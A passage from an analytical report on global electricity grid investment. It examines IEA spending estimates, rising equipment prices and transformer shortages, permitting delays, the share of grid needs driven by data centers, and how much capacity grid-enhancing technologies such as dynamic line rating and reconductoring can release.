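This does not mean that the need itself has stayed at USD 600 billion. In all of the IEA's scenarios, grid investment in 2035 is about 30–70% higher than in 2026. Starting from USD 550 billion, that is a range of roughly USD 715 billion to USD 935 billion, and the September study's USD 930 billion falls at its upper end. If spending grew at a constant rate toward those levels, it would pass through about USD 620–700 billion in 2030. (This is an interpolation and not an IEA figure.)

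| Need in 2030 (USD billion) | Starting point (USD billion) | Still to add (USD billion) | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 400, as in *Electricity 2026* | 200 | 8.4% |
| 600 | 450 in 2025 | 150 | 5.9% |
| 600 | 550 in 2026 | 50 | 2.2% |
| 620–700, from the 2035 scenarios | 550 in 2026 | 70–150 | 3–6% |
| 811, net zero | 550 in 2026 | 261 | 10.2% |

The fourth row is probably the best guide because its starting point and target both come from the same recent IEA data. It gives a gap of USD 70–150 billion a year, well under the USD 200 billion in *Electricity 2026*. The last row is only approximate because it combines an IEA starting point with a BloombergNEF target. By the same mixed comparison, the world already spends more than the USD 483 billion that BloombergNEF's economics-led scenario originally required for 2030.

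### How much of the extra money buys extra grid?

Suppose a utility buys 100 transformers at USD 1 million each, spending USD 100 million. The next year it spends 20% more, but the price has risen by 10% to USD 1.1 million each. Its USD 120 million buys 109 transformers, only 9% more than the year before.

The IEA attributes part of the recent worldwide rise in grid spending to higher prices for transformers, cables and overhead lines. It adjusts its figures to constant 2025 dollars, which removes general inflation. But when transformer prices rise faster than prices overall, the excess remains in the figures and looks like additional investment.

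Rising prices could absorb much of the growth in grid spending. According to the IEA, prices for key grid components nearly doubled in five years, an increase of almost 15% a year. If all grid costs rose that fast, a 20% increase in spending would buy only about 4% more equipment. The actual figure for 2026 should be higher, because utilities also pay for labor, land and construction, which may rise in price more slowly. But even a 10% rise in overall costs would have cancelled out nearly all of the 11% growth in spending in 2025.

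Price rises also weaken the comparison with USD 600 billion. If grid costs rose 3% a year faster than general inflation, work that cost USD 600 billion in 2025 would cost about USD 695 billion in 2030. Companies could then spend the IEA's target amount and still build much less than the IEA intended.

A physical measure would avoid this problem. One candidate is technical curtailment, the share of wind and solar output that operators order plants to hold back because the network cannot take it. The IEA reports that it has risen in several countries:

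| Share of output curtailed | Earlier | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| UK, onshore wind | 6% (2022) | 8.5% |
| China, wind | 2.7% (2023) | 4.1% |
| China, solar | 2% (2023) | 3.2% |
| Chile, wind and solar | – | 15%, the highest since 2017 |

Preliminary data for 2025 show that China curtailed more than 5% of both its wind and solar power, although it was one of the regions leading the growth in grid spending. Curtailment is also an imperfect measure of the gap. A line that can carry all the midday solar power is partly unused for the rest of the day, and the IEA warns that keeping curtailment near zero can make the power system more expensive overall. Still, a steady rise in curtailment suggests that power plants are being added faster than the lines to serve them.

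### Spending on grids and on power plants

Grid investment can also be compared with spending on power plants, since new plants need lines. The world spent about USD 960 billion on generation in 2025, according to IEA figures reported by Kizhakedath, so it invested USD 0.47 in grids for every dollar spent on power plants. For 2026, the IEA expects renewables to receive USD 665 billion, or 70% of generation spending. Total generation spending would then be USD 950 billion, and the ratio of grid to generation spending would rise to about 0.58. In the high-electrification scenario for 2035, grids receive USD 930 billion and generation about USD 1.5 trillion, a ratio of 0.62.

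By this measure, the imbalance is shrinking quickly. In February the IEA described grid investment as lagging far behind generation, but in May it wrote that spending on electricity supply was now leaning toward grids and storage. Down To Earth's *Clean energy investment saved fuel importers 260 billion in 2025* reported that global investment in the power sector grew by 7% to USD 1.5 trillion in 2025. Grids accounted for nearly half of the increase of about USD 100 billion.

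However, the ratio is a poor measure of need, mainly because solar panels have become so cheap. According to the IEA, the world spent USD 170 billion on solar in 2015 and added 55 GW. In 2025 it spent USD 400 billion and added 580 GW. Each dollar spent on solar now adds about 4.5 times as much capacity that may need a connection, so a ratio that was adequate in 2015 could be much too low today.

Other factors can change the ratio without changing what the grid can do. Higher transformer prices raise it. Gas turbines on data center sites lower it, because they count as generation but may need little or no new transmission. Customers, nearly all in the United States, ordered USD 28 billion worth of turbines for such on-site plants in 2025. The right ratio also differs between countries, since one with remote hydropower needs more transmission than one with power plants next to its cities.

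### Which countries are spending more?

Europe, the United States and China accounted for more than two-thirds of the growth in grid investment from 2023 to 2025, according to the IEA. China's State Grid Corporation, the larger of the country's grid companies, has an approved budget of USD 100 billion for 2026, almost a fifth of the world total. By comparison, India's Central Electricity Authority plans to invest USD 91 billion in transmission over the whole period to 2035–36. (The Indian plan leaves out distribution, so the difference is somewhat smaller than it looks.)

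EU grid investment could rise further, to an average of $120 billion a year through 2040, according to *World Energy Outlook 2026*, the IEA's main yearly forecast (reported in Kizhakedath, 2026, *European Union Grid Investment Could Reach $120 Billion Annually*). This is more than twice the EU's average annual spending over the previous 15 years. The figure comes from a scenario where governments speed up electrification to reduce their dependence on imported fuel.

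The concentration of grid investment growth in three regions looks less lopsided when compared with the demand forecast. The IEA expects China to account for close to half of the growth in world electricity demand through 2030, advanced economies for about a fifth, and other emerging economies for the remaining 30% or so. The share of grid investment growth in these other emerging economies must be below a third, because the third outside the three regions also includes rich countries such as Japan and Canada. How far below is unclear, but the IEA found that emerging and developing economies outside China received only 10% of the growth in overall energy investment over the past decade.

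One reason is the cost of capital, the return that lenders and investors demand. It matters a great deal for grids because companies pay for a line at the start and recover the money over decades. For example, if a USD 100 million line is financed over 30 years in equal yearly payments, each payment is USD 6.5 million at an interest rate of 5% and USD 10.6 million at 10%. At the higher rate, customers pay 63% more for the same line. These rates are illustrative, but the IEA confirms that poorer countries face much higher financing costs, and it warns that the 2026 conflict in the Middle East has pushed up long-term borrowing costs further.

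Bringing electricity to everyone who lacks it would require comparatively little grid investment. In the IEA's scenario, universal access by 2035 would cost USD 250 billion over the decade, with a little over half going to grids. The grid share comes to about USD 14 billion a year, less than 3% of what the world is spending on grids in 2026.

### How much of the need comes from data centers?

According to Aminoff, data centers directly cause 3% of the grid investment that BloombergNEF expects between 2025 and 2050. That is about USD 470 billion of the USD 15.8 trillion total, or USD 18 billion a year. Replacing old equipment and connecting renewable power plants account for much more. Electric vehicle charging is among the largest causes on the demand side.

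According to BloombergNEF, electric cars require more grid than data centers do because drivers charge when power is cheap, which is around midday in a system with a lot of solar. Many cars then draw power at once and create a new peak, which the grid must be able to carry. The location of the demand probably adds to the cost. A 200 MW data center connects at one point, usually at high voltage, while 200 MW of car charging means about 29,000 cars at 7 kilowatts each, spread across thousands of streets, each with cables and a transformer that may be too small. Distribution grids already take slightly more of the spending in BloombergNEF's scenario than transmission does.

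The 3% figure excludes the lines that connect new power plants built to supply data centers. BloombergNEF says this indirect spending is needed but, in Aminoff's summary, doesn't quantify it. The IEA's projection of additional energy-related investment for data centers gives a rough ceiling of about USD 480 billion from 2026 to 2030, or USD 96 billion a year. Its 2025 estimate of over USD 100 billion included power plants, electrical equipment and grid upgrades. Even if the whole USD 96 billion went to grids, it would be 16% of the USD 600 billion a year that the IEA considers necessary by 2030, and the real share is probably much closer to 3%.

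Data centers account for a larger share of the increase in grid investment than of the total, because little of the spending on them replaces old lines. If all of the USD 18 billion a year were new spending, it would make up about 9% of the rise from USD 400 billion to USD 600 billion. The share is bound to be higher in the United States, where data centers account for about half of the growth in electricity demand.

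The technology industry could afford this. The IEA projects USD 3.9 trillion of investment in data centers worldwide between 2026 and 2030, an average of USD 780 billion a year. That is about 40% more than the world will spend on electricity grids in 2026.

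## Why does building new grid take so long?

Planning, permitting and building new grid infrastructure can take 5 to 15 years, according to the IEA, compared with 1 to 3 years for a data center and 1 to 5 for a solar or wind farm. A data center can therefore be finished years before the line meant to supply it.

The 5–15 year range, which the IEA was already using in 2023, does not fit every country. *Building the Future Transmission Grid* puts the average time to develop an extra-high-voltage line at eight years in Europe and the United States, three in India and 1.5 in China. Some of the difference may come from when each count starts, because planners can discuss a line for years before anyone applies for a permit. China also makes most of its own equipment. But construction is much the same everywhere, so permitting probably explains most of the gap. The IEA considers permitting the primary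 cause of delay in transmission projects, particularly in rich countries.

### From the first plan to a working line

A utility starts by forecasting demand and simulating the grid to see whether it needs a new line and how large it should be. It then chooses a route, surveys the land and negotiates with the owners. A long line crosses many properties and jurisdictions, and one refusal can delay the whole line. A data center developer needs permission for only one site and can go elsewhere if a town refuses.

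SunZia, a 550-mile line designed to carry 3,000 MW from wind farms in New Mexico to Arizona, shows how long building new grid can take. Its developers applied in 2008 to the Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal land on the route. The agency approved the line in 2015, but New Mexico's utility regulator rejected the project's application in 2018. The developers then sought approval for a changed route that interfered less with a military missile range. Tribes and conservation groups sued after construction began, but a federal judge declined to stop the work.

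| SunZia | Dates | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Federal application to first approval | September 2008 to January 2015 | 6 years 4 months |
| First approval to approval of the changed route | January 2015 to May 2023 | 8 years 4 months |
| Final approval to start of construction | May to September 2023 | 4 months |
| Construction, as planned | September 2023 to 2026 | about 3 years |

Getting permission took about five times as long as construction was planned to take. Procurement has no row because it overlapped with the other stages. SunZia is an extreme case that took well over the eight-year average.

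More money could have shortened parts of this process. An agency with more staff can review an application sooner, and a developer can offer landowners more or pay for a route that fewer people oppose. Neither guarantees a regulator's consent or a quick court ruling. Money helps more during construction, when extra crews can work on several sections at once. A shortage of money can also cause delays. Harmony Link, a planned cable between Poland and Lithuania, was pushed back from 2025 to 2028 because of budget overruns.

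The time a utility saves also depends on which stages overlap. Suppose a line needs one year of planning, one year for route and land, four years for permits, three years to obtain equipment and two years for construction. Done one after another, these stages take 11 years. If the utility orders the equipment when it applies for the permits, the total falls to eight. If a reform then cuts permitting from four years to two, the total falls only to seven, because the equipment still takes three years to arrive. Ordering early is also risky, since a utility that fails to get its permits may be left with equipment designed for a line it cannot build.

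For many data centers, waiting for equipment delays connection more than permitting does. A site next to a strong existing line may need only a new substation, on land the developer already controls. The connection date may then depend on when the transformer arrives.

### Scarce transformers, cables and switchgear

The IEA surveyed the industry in 2024 about the components of transmission grids. Its price figures exclude general inflation.

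| Component | Time to obtain | Price change since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers | up to 4 years | about +75% |
| Cables | 2–3 years | nearly doubled |
| Direct-current cables, often used over long distances | more than 5 years | – |

Average procurement times for transformers and cables nearly doubled after 2021, but the price increases happened over a longer period. *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures*, an IEA press release about the survey, gives 2021 as the start of both increases in its subtitle but measures prices from 2019 in its text.

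Other estimates of the rise in transformer prices are close to the IEA's. Power Magazine reports a 77% increase since 2019, based on data from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (pv magazine, 2026) gives BloombergNEF's figure of 79% for the United States. Wood Mackenzie also found average waits of 128 weeks for power transformers in mid-2025 and 144 weeks for the units that connect power plants to the transmission grid. Smaller transformers for distribution grids had become easier to get.

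Switchgear, the breakers and switches that disconnect a faulty line, is less of a problem at lower voltages. Standard medium-voltage systems take 24 to 32 weeks to deliver, according to *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing*, Power Peak Digest's summary of research by the consulting company Rystad Energy. High-voltage circuit breakers can take two to three years in Europe and North America.

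Manufacturers cannot quickly make more of the largest transformers, because engineers design each one for its place in the grid and the factory needs special drying ovens and a high-power test laboratory. New cable factories also take three to four years to build, the IEA estimates. Materials can be another bottleneck. A transformer's core is made of grain-oriented electrical steel, which accounts for more than 20% of the transformer's cost and is made by only one mill in the United States, according to Fortune's *America’s grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton machine designed in the 1800s* (2026).

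Manufacturers also remember periods when orders dried up, and phantom projects in the connection queues make future orders harder to predict. A company risks an idle factory if it expands too much, but still has a long order book and high prices if it expands too little. According to the IEA, makers of grid equipment earned an 11% return on their investment in late 2025, and their capital spending in the first three quarters of that year was only 12% higher than in 2024.

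### Is the equipment shortage easing?

Rystad Energy found that prices for transformers and switchgear rose by only 1–3% in 2025, less than consumer prices, although cable prices rose by about 12%. By 2026, waiting times for equipment had largely stopped growing but were still long. Rystad's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026) puts them at over 12 months for most power transformers and over 24 months for the largest. Buyers in the United States may wait longer. ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) cites analysts at PwC, an accounting and consulting company, who found waits of up to four years for high-capacity units.

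New transformer factories will help only gradually. Rystad expects manufacturers to add nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes (GVA, roughly equivalent to gigawatts) of yearly production capacity in 2026, about 4% of the 4,700 GVA that existed in 2025. Some of this capacity will be for smaller units. For example, Hitachi's planned factory in Mississippi will make transformers of 10 to 160 megavolt-amperes for voltages up to 230 kilovolts, according to *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers* (Walton, 2026).

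Utilities could get equipment sooner by buying it from factories with spare capacity. One Chinese manufacturer, JSHP, has reportedly delivered 765-kilovolt units to the United States in a year, while some American and European manufacturers quote three to six years. Tariffs, or a government's reluctance to rely on Chinese equipment, could remove that option.

Yao and Dvorkin (2026), of Johns Hopkins University, are more pessimistic. In *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*, they estimated how much equipment the United States will need by 2030 and compared the materials this requires with the likely supply. If demand grows fast, the country will be about 270 GVA short, or 28.5% of what it needs, with copper becoming the first constraint from 2027. The total includes solar inverters and backup power systems for data centers. Tuddenham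 (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, reports that the shortfall for transformers alone is almost 15%. There is none if demand grows modestly.

The copper result looks doubtful. Yao and Dvorkin used materials as a stand-in for factory capacity because manufacturers keep production data private. Even if all the missing equipment were their most copper-intensive type, which contains 519 tons of copper per GVA, it would need only about 140,000 tons. They cite a figure showing that Europe's grid expansion alone could use 324,000 tons in 2030. Transformer buyers could probably outbid other users for the 140,000 tons. Factory capacity seems a more likely limit, because buyers can't get more transformers until new factories are built.

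While the number of factory slots is fixed, paying more mainly changes who gets them. In Europe and the United States, buyers now reserve slots years ahead, often before they settle the design. A data center developer can pay a premium and sign quickly, while a utility usually has to hold a tender under its regulator's rules. Trapnell (2026), in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*, quotes Dvorkin as saying that utilities have to outbid such developers and that the premium ends up on electricity bills. A utility that pays more can shorten its own wait, but it lengthens another buyer's. If all utilities pay more, prices rise first, and production increases only once manufacturers trust the demand enough to add capacity.

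Long-term contracts give manufacturers a reason to expand production. Under a framework agreement, a utility commits to buy a certain volume over several years, at prices that usually follow inflation or the cost of materials. Sweden's transmission operator signed one with Hitachi Energy for transformers for delivery from 2027 to 2032. Such agreements are common in Europe, while American utilities still mostly order project by project.

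### Finding skilled workers

About 8 million people build, maintain and operate grids, and the IEA expects the world to need another 1.5 million by 2030. The IEA calls this a gap, but the figure is a forecast of job growth, not a count of vacancies. The growth rate is about 2.4% a year from 2023, which seems modest. About 80% of the new jobs will be in emerging and developing economies, leaving roughly 300,000 in rich countries, where lines take longest to build.

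The total, however, does not show shortages of particular skills or count the people needed to replace those who retire. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay and maintain submarine cables, and experienced crews are scarce too. Transformer factories, power plants and data centers also compete for engineers and electricians. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that shortages of skilled labor are threatening even data center projects backed by big technology companies.

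Higher wages can attract electricians from other projects within weeks, but they take years to increase the total number of electricians because new ones must be trained.

### Why regulators hesitate

Before a regulated utility can raise its prices to pay for a new line, it must persuade its regulator that customers need the line and that the cost is reasonable. The regulator then adds the cost to the rate base, the stock of assets on which the utility may earn a return, and customers pay it off over decades. Suppose a line costs USD 100 million, the utility writes it off over 40 years, and the regulator allows a return of 7%. In the first year, customers owe USD 2.5 million for the write-off and USD 7 million for the return, a total of USD 9.5 million before taxes and maintenance.

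If the utility builds that line for 500 MW of data centers and all of them arrive, they can cover its annual cost by paying USD 19,000 per megawatt. If only 100 MW arrives, the data centers pay USD 1.9 million a year at the same rate. Other customers must pay the remaining USD 7.6 million, unless a contract makes the developers pay for capacity they do not use. The regulator could also refuse to let the utility charge for the unused part. Many American states apply a "used and useful" test of this kind, which shifts the loss to shareholders and makes utilities wary of building early.

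Regulators have good reason to doubt utilities' demand forecasts, since utilities gain from high ones. Their caution also creates a deadlock. Regulators want proof of demand, such as a signed contract, before they approve a line, but a data center developer may not sign until the utility can promise a connection date.

### Building ahead of demand

The IEA wants regulators to allow anticipatory investment, which means building grid before customers have committed to using it. Without it, the grid cannot keep up with data centers, because extending the grid takes eight years and building a data center takes three. Electricity demand rises in all of the IEA's scenarios, so a new line will probably be used eventually. Clear long-term plans would also give manufacturers the confidence to expand.

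The objection is that a line built in the wrong place may go unused even if world demand grows. Only about a fifth of American data center requests are likely to lead to a project soon, and nobody can reliably tell which ones. Better use of existing lines could also make some new ones unnecessary. The IEA estimates that digital technologies could defer USD 1.8 trillion of grid investment by 2050. Late connections hurt developers most, but households may pay for an unused line for 40 years.

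Utilities can avoid much of this risk by doing only the slow, cheap stages early. Suppose planning, land options and permits make up 5% of the cost of a USD 100 million line. A utility could prepare five routes for USD 25 million and later build whichever one it needs for another USD 95 million. Building all five would cost USD 500 million. In the earlier example of an 11-year project, equipment and construction would take another five years once the route was prepared. However, permits can expire, and an agency may refuse to grant one for a line that nobody yet needs.

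Utilities could also order transformers in advance with fairly little risk if they agreed on standard designs, a reform that Dvorkin and Yao support. A standard transformer bought for a data center that never opens can go to another substation or replace an old unit. With the equipment in stock and the route approved, only the two years of construction would remain, about as long as the data center takes to build. Building ahead is much harder to justify for a long line that serves a single data center, because the utility cannot move the line if the developer leaves.

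## How much more power can existing lines carry?

The IEA estimates that system operators could connect 1,200–1,600 GW of the advanced-stage projects sooner by making better use of the existing grid. That is about half to two-thirds of the 2,500 GW in queues. (The IEA's press release, *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, gives only the upper figure.) Non-firm connections, whose users let the operator limit their power at certain times, would provide 750–900 GW of the total. The other 450–700 GW would come from technology.

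That technology includes grid-enhancing technologies, which are hardware and software that let existing lines and transformers carry more power without new routes. The IEA's figure also includes heavier work on existing routes, such as hanging new wires or raising the voltage.

### What limits a line

Current heats a wire until the wire loses heat as fast as it gains it. The standard calculation, IEEE 738, balances four flows of heat for each meter of line:

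$$q_c + q_r = q_s + I^2 R$$

The surrounding air carries away $q_c$ and the wire radiates $q_r$. On the other side, the sun adds $q_s$, and the current $I$ adds $I^2R$, where $R$ is the resistance of one meter of wire. Solving for the current at the highest temperature the wire may safely reach gives the line's rating:

$$I_{max} = \sqrt{\frac{q_c + q_r - q_s}{R(T_{max})}}$$

*Sensitivity Analysis of Dynamic Line Rating for ACSR Conductors using IEEE-738* (Singh, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) applies the standard's formulas to a common aluminum-and-steel wire, 28 mm thick, with a temperature limit of 100°C. On a sunny day at 40°C, with a crosswind of 0.6 meters per second, the wire at its limit loses about 82 watts of heat per meter to the air and 39 by radiation, and gains 22 from the sun. It can then carry about 1,030 amperes. If the wind doubles to 1.2 meters per second, the wire can carry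 16% more current. A drop in air temperature from 40°C to 20°C has about the same effect.

The temperature limit often comes from sag, because safety rules set a minimum distance between the line and the ground. Suppose a 300-meter span hangs 8 meters below its supports. Heating it by 50°C makes the wire only about 29 cm longer, but its lowest point drops by about 1.8 meters. (This ignores a small change in tension.)

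Heat usually limits how much power lines shorter than about 100 km can carry, according to *Dynamic Line Ratings Counteract Transmission Investment Needs Driven by Climate Change* (Jones, Dvorkin and Craig, 2026). On longer lines, voltage or stability may set a lower limit, in which case cooler weather or a better wire adds little capacity.

### Ratings that follow the weather

Utilities have traditionally given each line a fixed limit, called a static rating, which assumes hot, sunny and almost windless weather, close to the worst case. Dynamic line rating uses measured and forecast weather instead. The IEA finds that lines can then typically carry 20–30% more power for around 90% of the year. The rating has to suit the hottest stretch, so one sheltered valley can limit how much the whole line carries.

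Results vary among US utilities. Energy Central's *Smart Transmission Tools Modernize America’s Power Grid*, a summary of a US Department of Energy article, reports a 25% gain in tests at Duquesne Light in Pennsylvania, but at most 14% at Oncor. PPL, another Pennsylvania utility, avoided a USD 12 million rebuild and cut congestion costs by USD 64 million.

A simpler method adjusts the rating for air temperature alone. FERC ruled in 2021 that American transmission operators must use it. Jones and colleagues modeled the mid-century power system of the western United States and found that temperature-adjusted ratings reduced the need for new transmission capacity by 13–29%. Full dynamic ratings, which also account for wind and sun, reduced it by 13–31%, only slightly more, probably because the hours that determine how much grid to build tend to be hot and still. Operators that already adjust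 for temperature already have part of the gain that the IEA measures relative to static ratings.

Better measurement can also lower a line's rating, which makes the grid safer but doesn't make room for new connections. Breakthrough Journal describes a line owned by the utility AES whose fixed winter rating was higher than what the line could actually carry.

Heat also limits how much power transformers can carry. The IEA estimates that dynamic transformer rating allows an average safe overload of about 10%, and more in cold climates. Wang, McKenna and colleagues (2026) found in *Benefits of Dynamic Thermal Rating for Distribution Transformers Under Accelerated Load Growth* that it works best where the weather varies a lot or demand peaks in cool periods. Data centers are a poor match because they run day and night and need the most cooling on hot days, so a transformer that mainly serves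 them has little chance to cool down.

### Rerouting power and releasing reserves

Power does not divide among parallel lines according to how much room each one has. More of it flows along the line with the lower reactance, a measure of how strongly a line opposes alternating current. Suppose lines A and B connect the same two substations and can each carry 300 MW, but A has half the reactance of B and so carries twice as much. When A reaches 300 MW, B is carrying only 150 MW. The pair is full at 450 MW, although the two ratings add up to 600 MW. (The N-1 rule would lower all of these numbers.)

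Advanced power flow control uses electronic devices to change a line's reactance. If a device raises line A's reactance to match line B's, the pair can carry the full 600 MW. In northern England, such devices freed more than 2 GW of capacity, equal to over 4% of Great Britain's peak demand. Several projects in Colombia freed more than 1.2 GW, almost 12% of the country's peak demand.

Topology optimization reroutes power without new devices on the lines. Software works out which circuit breakers in substations to open or close so that less power flows through the bottleneck. Case studies, mainly from the United States, show gains of more than 10% in congested areas.

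Storage used as a transmission asset can free capacity that operators hold in reserve under the N-1 rule. They may run a line at only about 70% of its limit so that it can carry the extra power if a parallel line fails. A battery on the receiving side can supply that power instead, which lets operators run the lines closer to 100%. The Victorian Big Battery in Australia adds 250 MW of summer peak capacity to the existing link between Victoria and New South Wales. It can deliver 300 MW for an hour and a half, long enough for operators to rearrange the system, but its owner cannot sell the energy held for this purpose. Germany's "Grid Booster", which works on the same principle, received its permit in 2025 and was due to start in 2026.

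### New wires and higher voltages

Reconductoring replaces a line's wires but keeps its towers. Advanced conductors carry more current and sag less when hot, and the IEA says they can double the power a line carries. The existing towers can often support them because many are stronger than their original wires required, according to CleanTechnica's *Unlocking Hidden Capacity in the Grid with Advanced Conductors* (2026). Reusing the towers avoids the full permitting procedure that a new route needs. TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, is raising the limit on part of its 380-kilovolt grid from 2,500 to 4,000 amperes, a gain of 60%.

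The IEA considers about 20% of existing US lines candidates for new wires, especially those shorter than 50 miles. Over 70% of US utilities have already installed advanced conductors, at least on a small scale. One obstacle is that crews usually have to switch a line off to rewire it, and the lines that most need more capacity are the hardest to take out of service.

Voltage uprating raises capacity because a line's power is proportional to its voltage multiplied by its current. National Grid in Britain is moving part of its network from 275 to 400 kilovolts, which gives 45% more power at the same current. Where voltage is the limit, capacity grows with the square of the voltage, so the same change adds 112%. This is why the Irish distribution company ESB Networks expects four times the capacity from doubling the voltage of its 10-kilovolt network. The work typically involves replacing towers,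 insulators and transformers, so it is in many ways like building a new line along the existing route.

| Technology | Capacity gain | Share of world grid it could cover | Cost (1 = lowest) | Firmness | Lead time | Potential on its own (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic line rating | 20–30% | 5–15% | 1 | low | 1–2 years | 165–230 |
| Dynamic transformer rating | 5–15% | 5–15% | 1 | low | 1–2 years | 75–115 |
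| Topology optimization | 5–15% | 10–20% | 1 | medium | 1–2 years | 75–120 |
| Advanced power flow control | 10–20% | 10–20% | 2 | medium | 2–3 years | 165–260 |
| Storage as a transmission asset | 30–40% | 1–5% | 2 | medium | 2–3 years | 95–140 |
| Reconductoring | 50–100% | 1–5% | 3 | high | 3–4 years | 255–320 |
| Voltage uprating | 100–200% | 1–5% | 4 | high | 4–7 years | 360–460 |
| New high-voltage lines | – | – | 5 | high | 7+ years | – |

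All figures in the table are from the IEA. Firmness describes how much an operator can rely on the extra capacity, regardless of the weather or the state of the grid.

The World Resources Institute, an environmental research organization, estimates that a dynamic line rating project takes three months on average, much less than the IEA's estimate of one to two years. The shorter figure may cover only installation, without the time an operator needs to bring the new ratings into its control room. The institute also finds that advanced conductors can add about as much capacity as a new line at a fifth to a tenth of the cost per mile.

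### Why the seven estimates overlap

The estimates in the last column add up to 1,190–1,645 GW, but the IEA's combined figure is 450–700 GW, or about 40% of the sum. Several of the technologies relieve the same bottleneck, and once it is gone, something else becomes the limit.

Take lines A and B again, which together carry 450 MW, and suppose the substation at their far end can handle 600 MW. Used alone, the measures would have these effects:

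- A dynamic rating 25% above the static one raises the pair's limit to about 560 MW, a gain of 110 MW.
- Power flow control raises it to 600 MW, a gain of 150 MW.
- New wires that double A's capacity would allow 900 MW, but the substation stops the gain at 150 MW.

The separate gains from the three measures add up to about 410 MW, but installing all three delivers 150 MW. A utility that did so would have paid for two measures it did not need, at least until it enlarged the substation.

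The IEA does not explain in the notes to its estimate how it calculated the overlap. About half of the sum comes from new wires and higher voltages, which take three to seven years, a long time for measures meant to help in the near term. The five quicker technologies add up to 575–865 GW. If they overlap to the same degree as all seven, they would release roughly 220–370 GW. This rough calculation is not the IEA's, but it is probably a better guide to what technology could do by 2030.

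### How reliable is the IEA's method?

The IEA collected case studies and technical papers on how much capacity each technology had released. It then scaled the results up to whole countries and regions, using the length of their lines at each voltage, the types of wire, congestion, and average and peak demand.

Case studies probably overstate the technology's benefits. Utilities choose the lines where a tool should help most, and they have more reason to publish good results than disappointing ones. Northern England was highly congested before it gained its 2 GW, and the same devices would add less on an average line. The IEA partly allows for this by assuming that each technology suits only a small part of the grid.

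Those assumptions are very uncertain. For reconductoring, the IEA assumes a capacity gain of 50–100% on 1–5% of the grid. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.5% more capacity and multiplying the high ends gives 5%, a tenfold range. But the IEA's high estimate for reconductoring, 320 GW, is only 25% above its low one. The 450–700 GW range therefore looks too narrow for the evidence behind it, even though the wide ranges in the assumptions may reflect differences between countries that partly cancel out in a world total.

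The estimate also leaves out some limits that a connection study has to check. The IEA names voltage, short-circuit current, substation capacity and the hourly pattern of generation and demand. Most of these omissions make the estimate too high. For example, a project can't use a line's spare capacity if the substation is full.

Another difficulty is that the IEA derives hosting capacity, the amount of new generation, storage or load a grid can take, from gains in line capacity. If power has to pass through three lines in a row, raising each by 100 MW adds 300 MW of line capacity in total but lets only 100 MW more through. The IEA calls its figures a high-level estimate that can differ from real applications. The figures support the claim that existing grids could take hundreds of gigawatts more, but not a precise number.

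### Can the technology and non-firm totals be added?

The IEA's 1,200–1,600 GW is the sum of 750–900 GW and 450–700 GW. The IEA deducts overlap among the technologies but not between the technologies and non-firm connections, although both use the hours when the grid has spare capacity.

Suppose a line can carry 300 MW. Existing customers use 280 MW in the hottest 3% of hours and no more than 220 MW otherwise. A data center could have 20 MW of firm capacity, or 80 MW if it accepted cuts in the hottest 3% of hours. If the utility then introduces a dynamic rating that adds 75 MW in all but the hottest 10% of hours, the data center still gets only 80 MW on the same terms, because the line is still limited to 300 MW in some of the hours when the data center expects full power. To get 155 MW, it would have to accept cuts in the hottest 10% of hours.

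The sum can also count one project twice. A developer might take a non-firm connection in 2027 and receive a firm one in 2030, after the utility rewires the line. That project would have used capacity from both totals.

New wires and higher voltages combine better with non-firm connections, because they raise the limit in every hour and so leave more spare capacity when the lines are lightly used. If the gains overlapped completely, the total would be only 750–900 GW. The true figure is probably between that and the IEA's.

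### Would the capacity be where data centers want it?

If queued projects shared the technology gains in proportion to their size, data centers would get about 28–43 GW, less than a third of the 150 GW they have in advanced stages. They could also get less. The IEA used data for whole countries and regions, which cannot show whether the capacity is near a particular city.

Much of the congestion lies between windy or sunny regions and the cities that use their power, and relieving it helps power plants most directly. A data center on the city side of the bottleneck also benefits if its local substation has spare capacity. One on the power plants' side may not need the extra line capacity, because it uses power that would otherwise have to cross the bottleneck.

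Dynamic ratings suit wind farms particularly well, because the wind that turns the turbines also cools the lines. But Jones and colleagues note that high temperatures raise demand and lower line ratings, and tend to coincide with weak wind. A data center that needs full power on a hot, still afternoon therefore cannot rely on a dynamic rating unless it has a battery or agrees to use less.

Reconductoring is more promising for data centers because it provides firm capacity and works best on short lines, which are common around cities. *Amping Up the Grid* (2026), by the American clean energy group ClearPath, models a case with high data center demand in which nearly 75% of the capacity added to the US grid by 2030 comes from new wires on existing routes. But a data center may still have to wait for a new transformer.

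### Why utilities have been slow

According to the IEA, dynamic line rating has spread slowly mainly because operators are cautious and few regulators reward them for efficiency, not because of the technology. The caution is understandable, since an operator who sends more power through a line gets most of the blame for a blackout but little credit for cheaper electricity.

Regulated utilities also have a financial incentive to build, because they earn a return on what they invest. At a return of 7%, the USD 12 million rebuild that PPL avoided would have earned about USD 840,000 in its first year, compared with USD 70,000 for a monitoring system costing USD 1 million.

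Planners must guarantee supply in the worst hour, and they worry that a plan based on changing ratings would depend too much on which year's weather they chose. Jones and colleagues found that, across 50 simulated weather years, the investment planned for individual lines varied about as much under static ratings as under dynamic ones. The worry therefore seems misplaced, at least in their simplified model of the western grid.

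Some utilities may also hold back because the benefit is small where they operate. In *The System Value of Grid-Enhancing Technologies under Alternative Transmission Deployment Strategies*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Knittel, Senga and Vuppanapalli (2026) found that grid-enhancing technologies could save up to USD 1.34 billion a year across the US power system in 2035. But raising capacity by 30% on a tenth of the eligible lines, chosen by how often they were congested, saved only about USD 25 million a year. A few well-placed devices may solve a local problem but save little nationally.

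US regulators have begun to push utilities harder to consider grid-enhancing technologies. FERC's Order 1920 requires utilities to evaluate these technologies when they plan transmission, but not to install them. In July 2026, FERC's chairman said the regulator was looking at incentives (Howland, 2026, *FERC eyes ‘grid-enhancing technology’ incentives*). Speakers at an industry conference in November thought that utilities already had the basic tools for a more flexible grid (Martucci, 2026, *Utility, tech officials see opportunities to increase grid utilization*).

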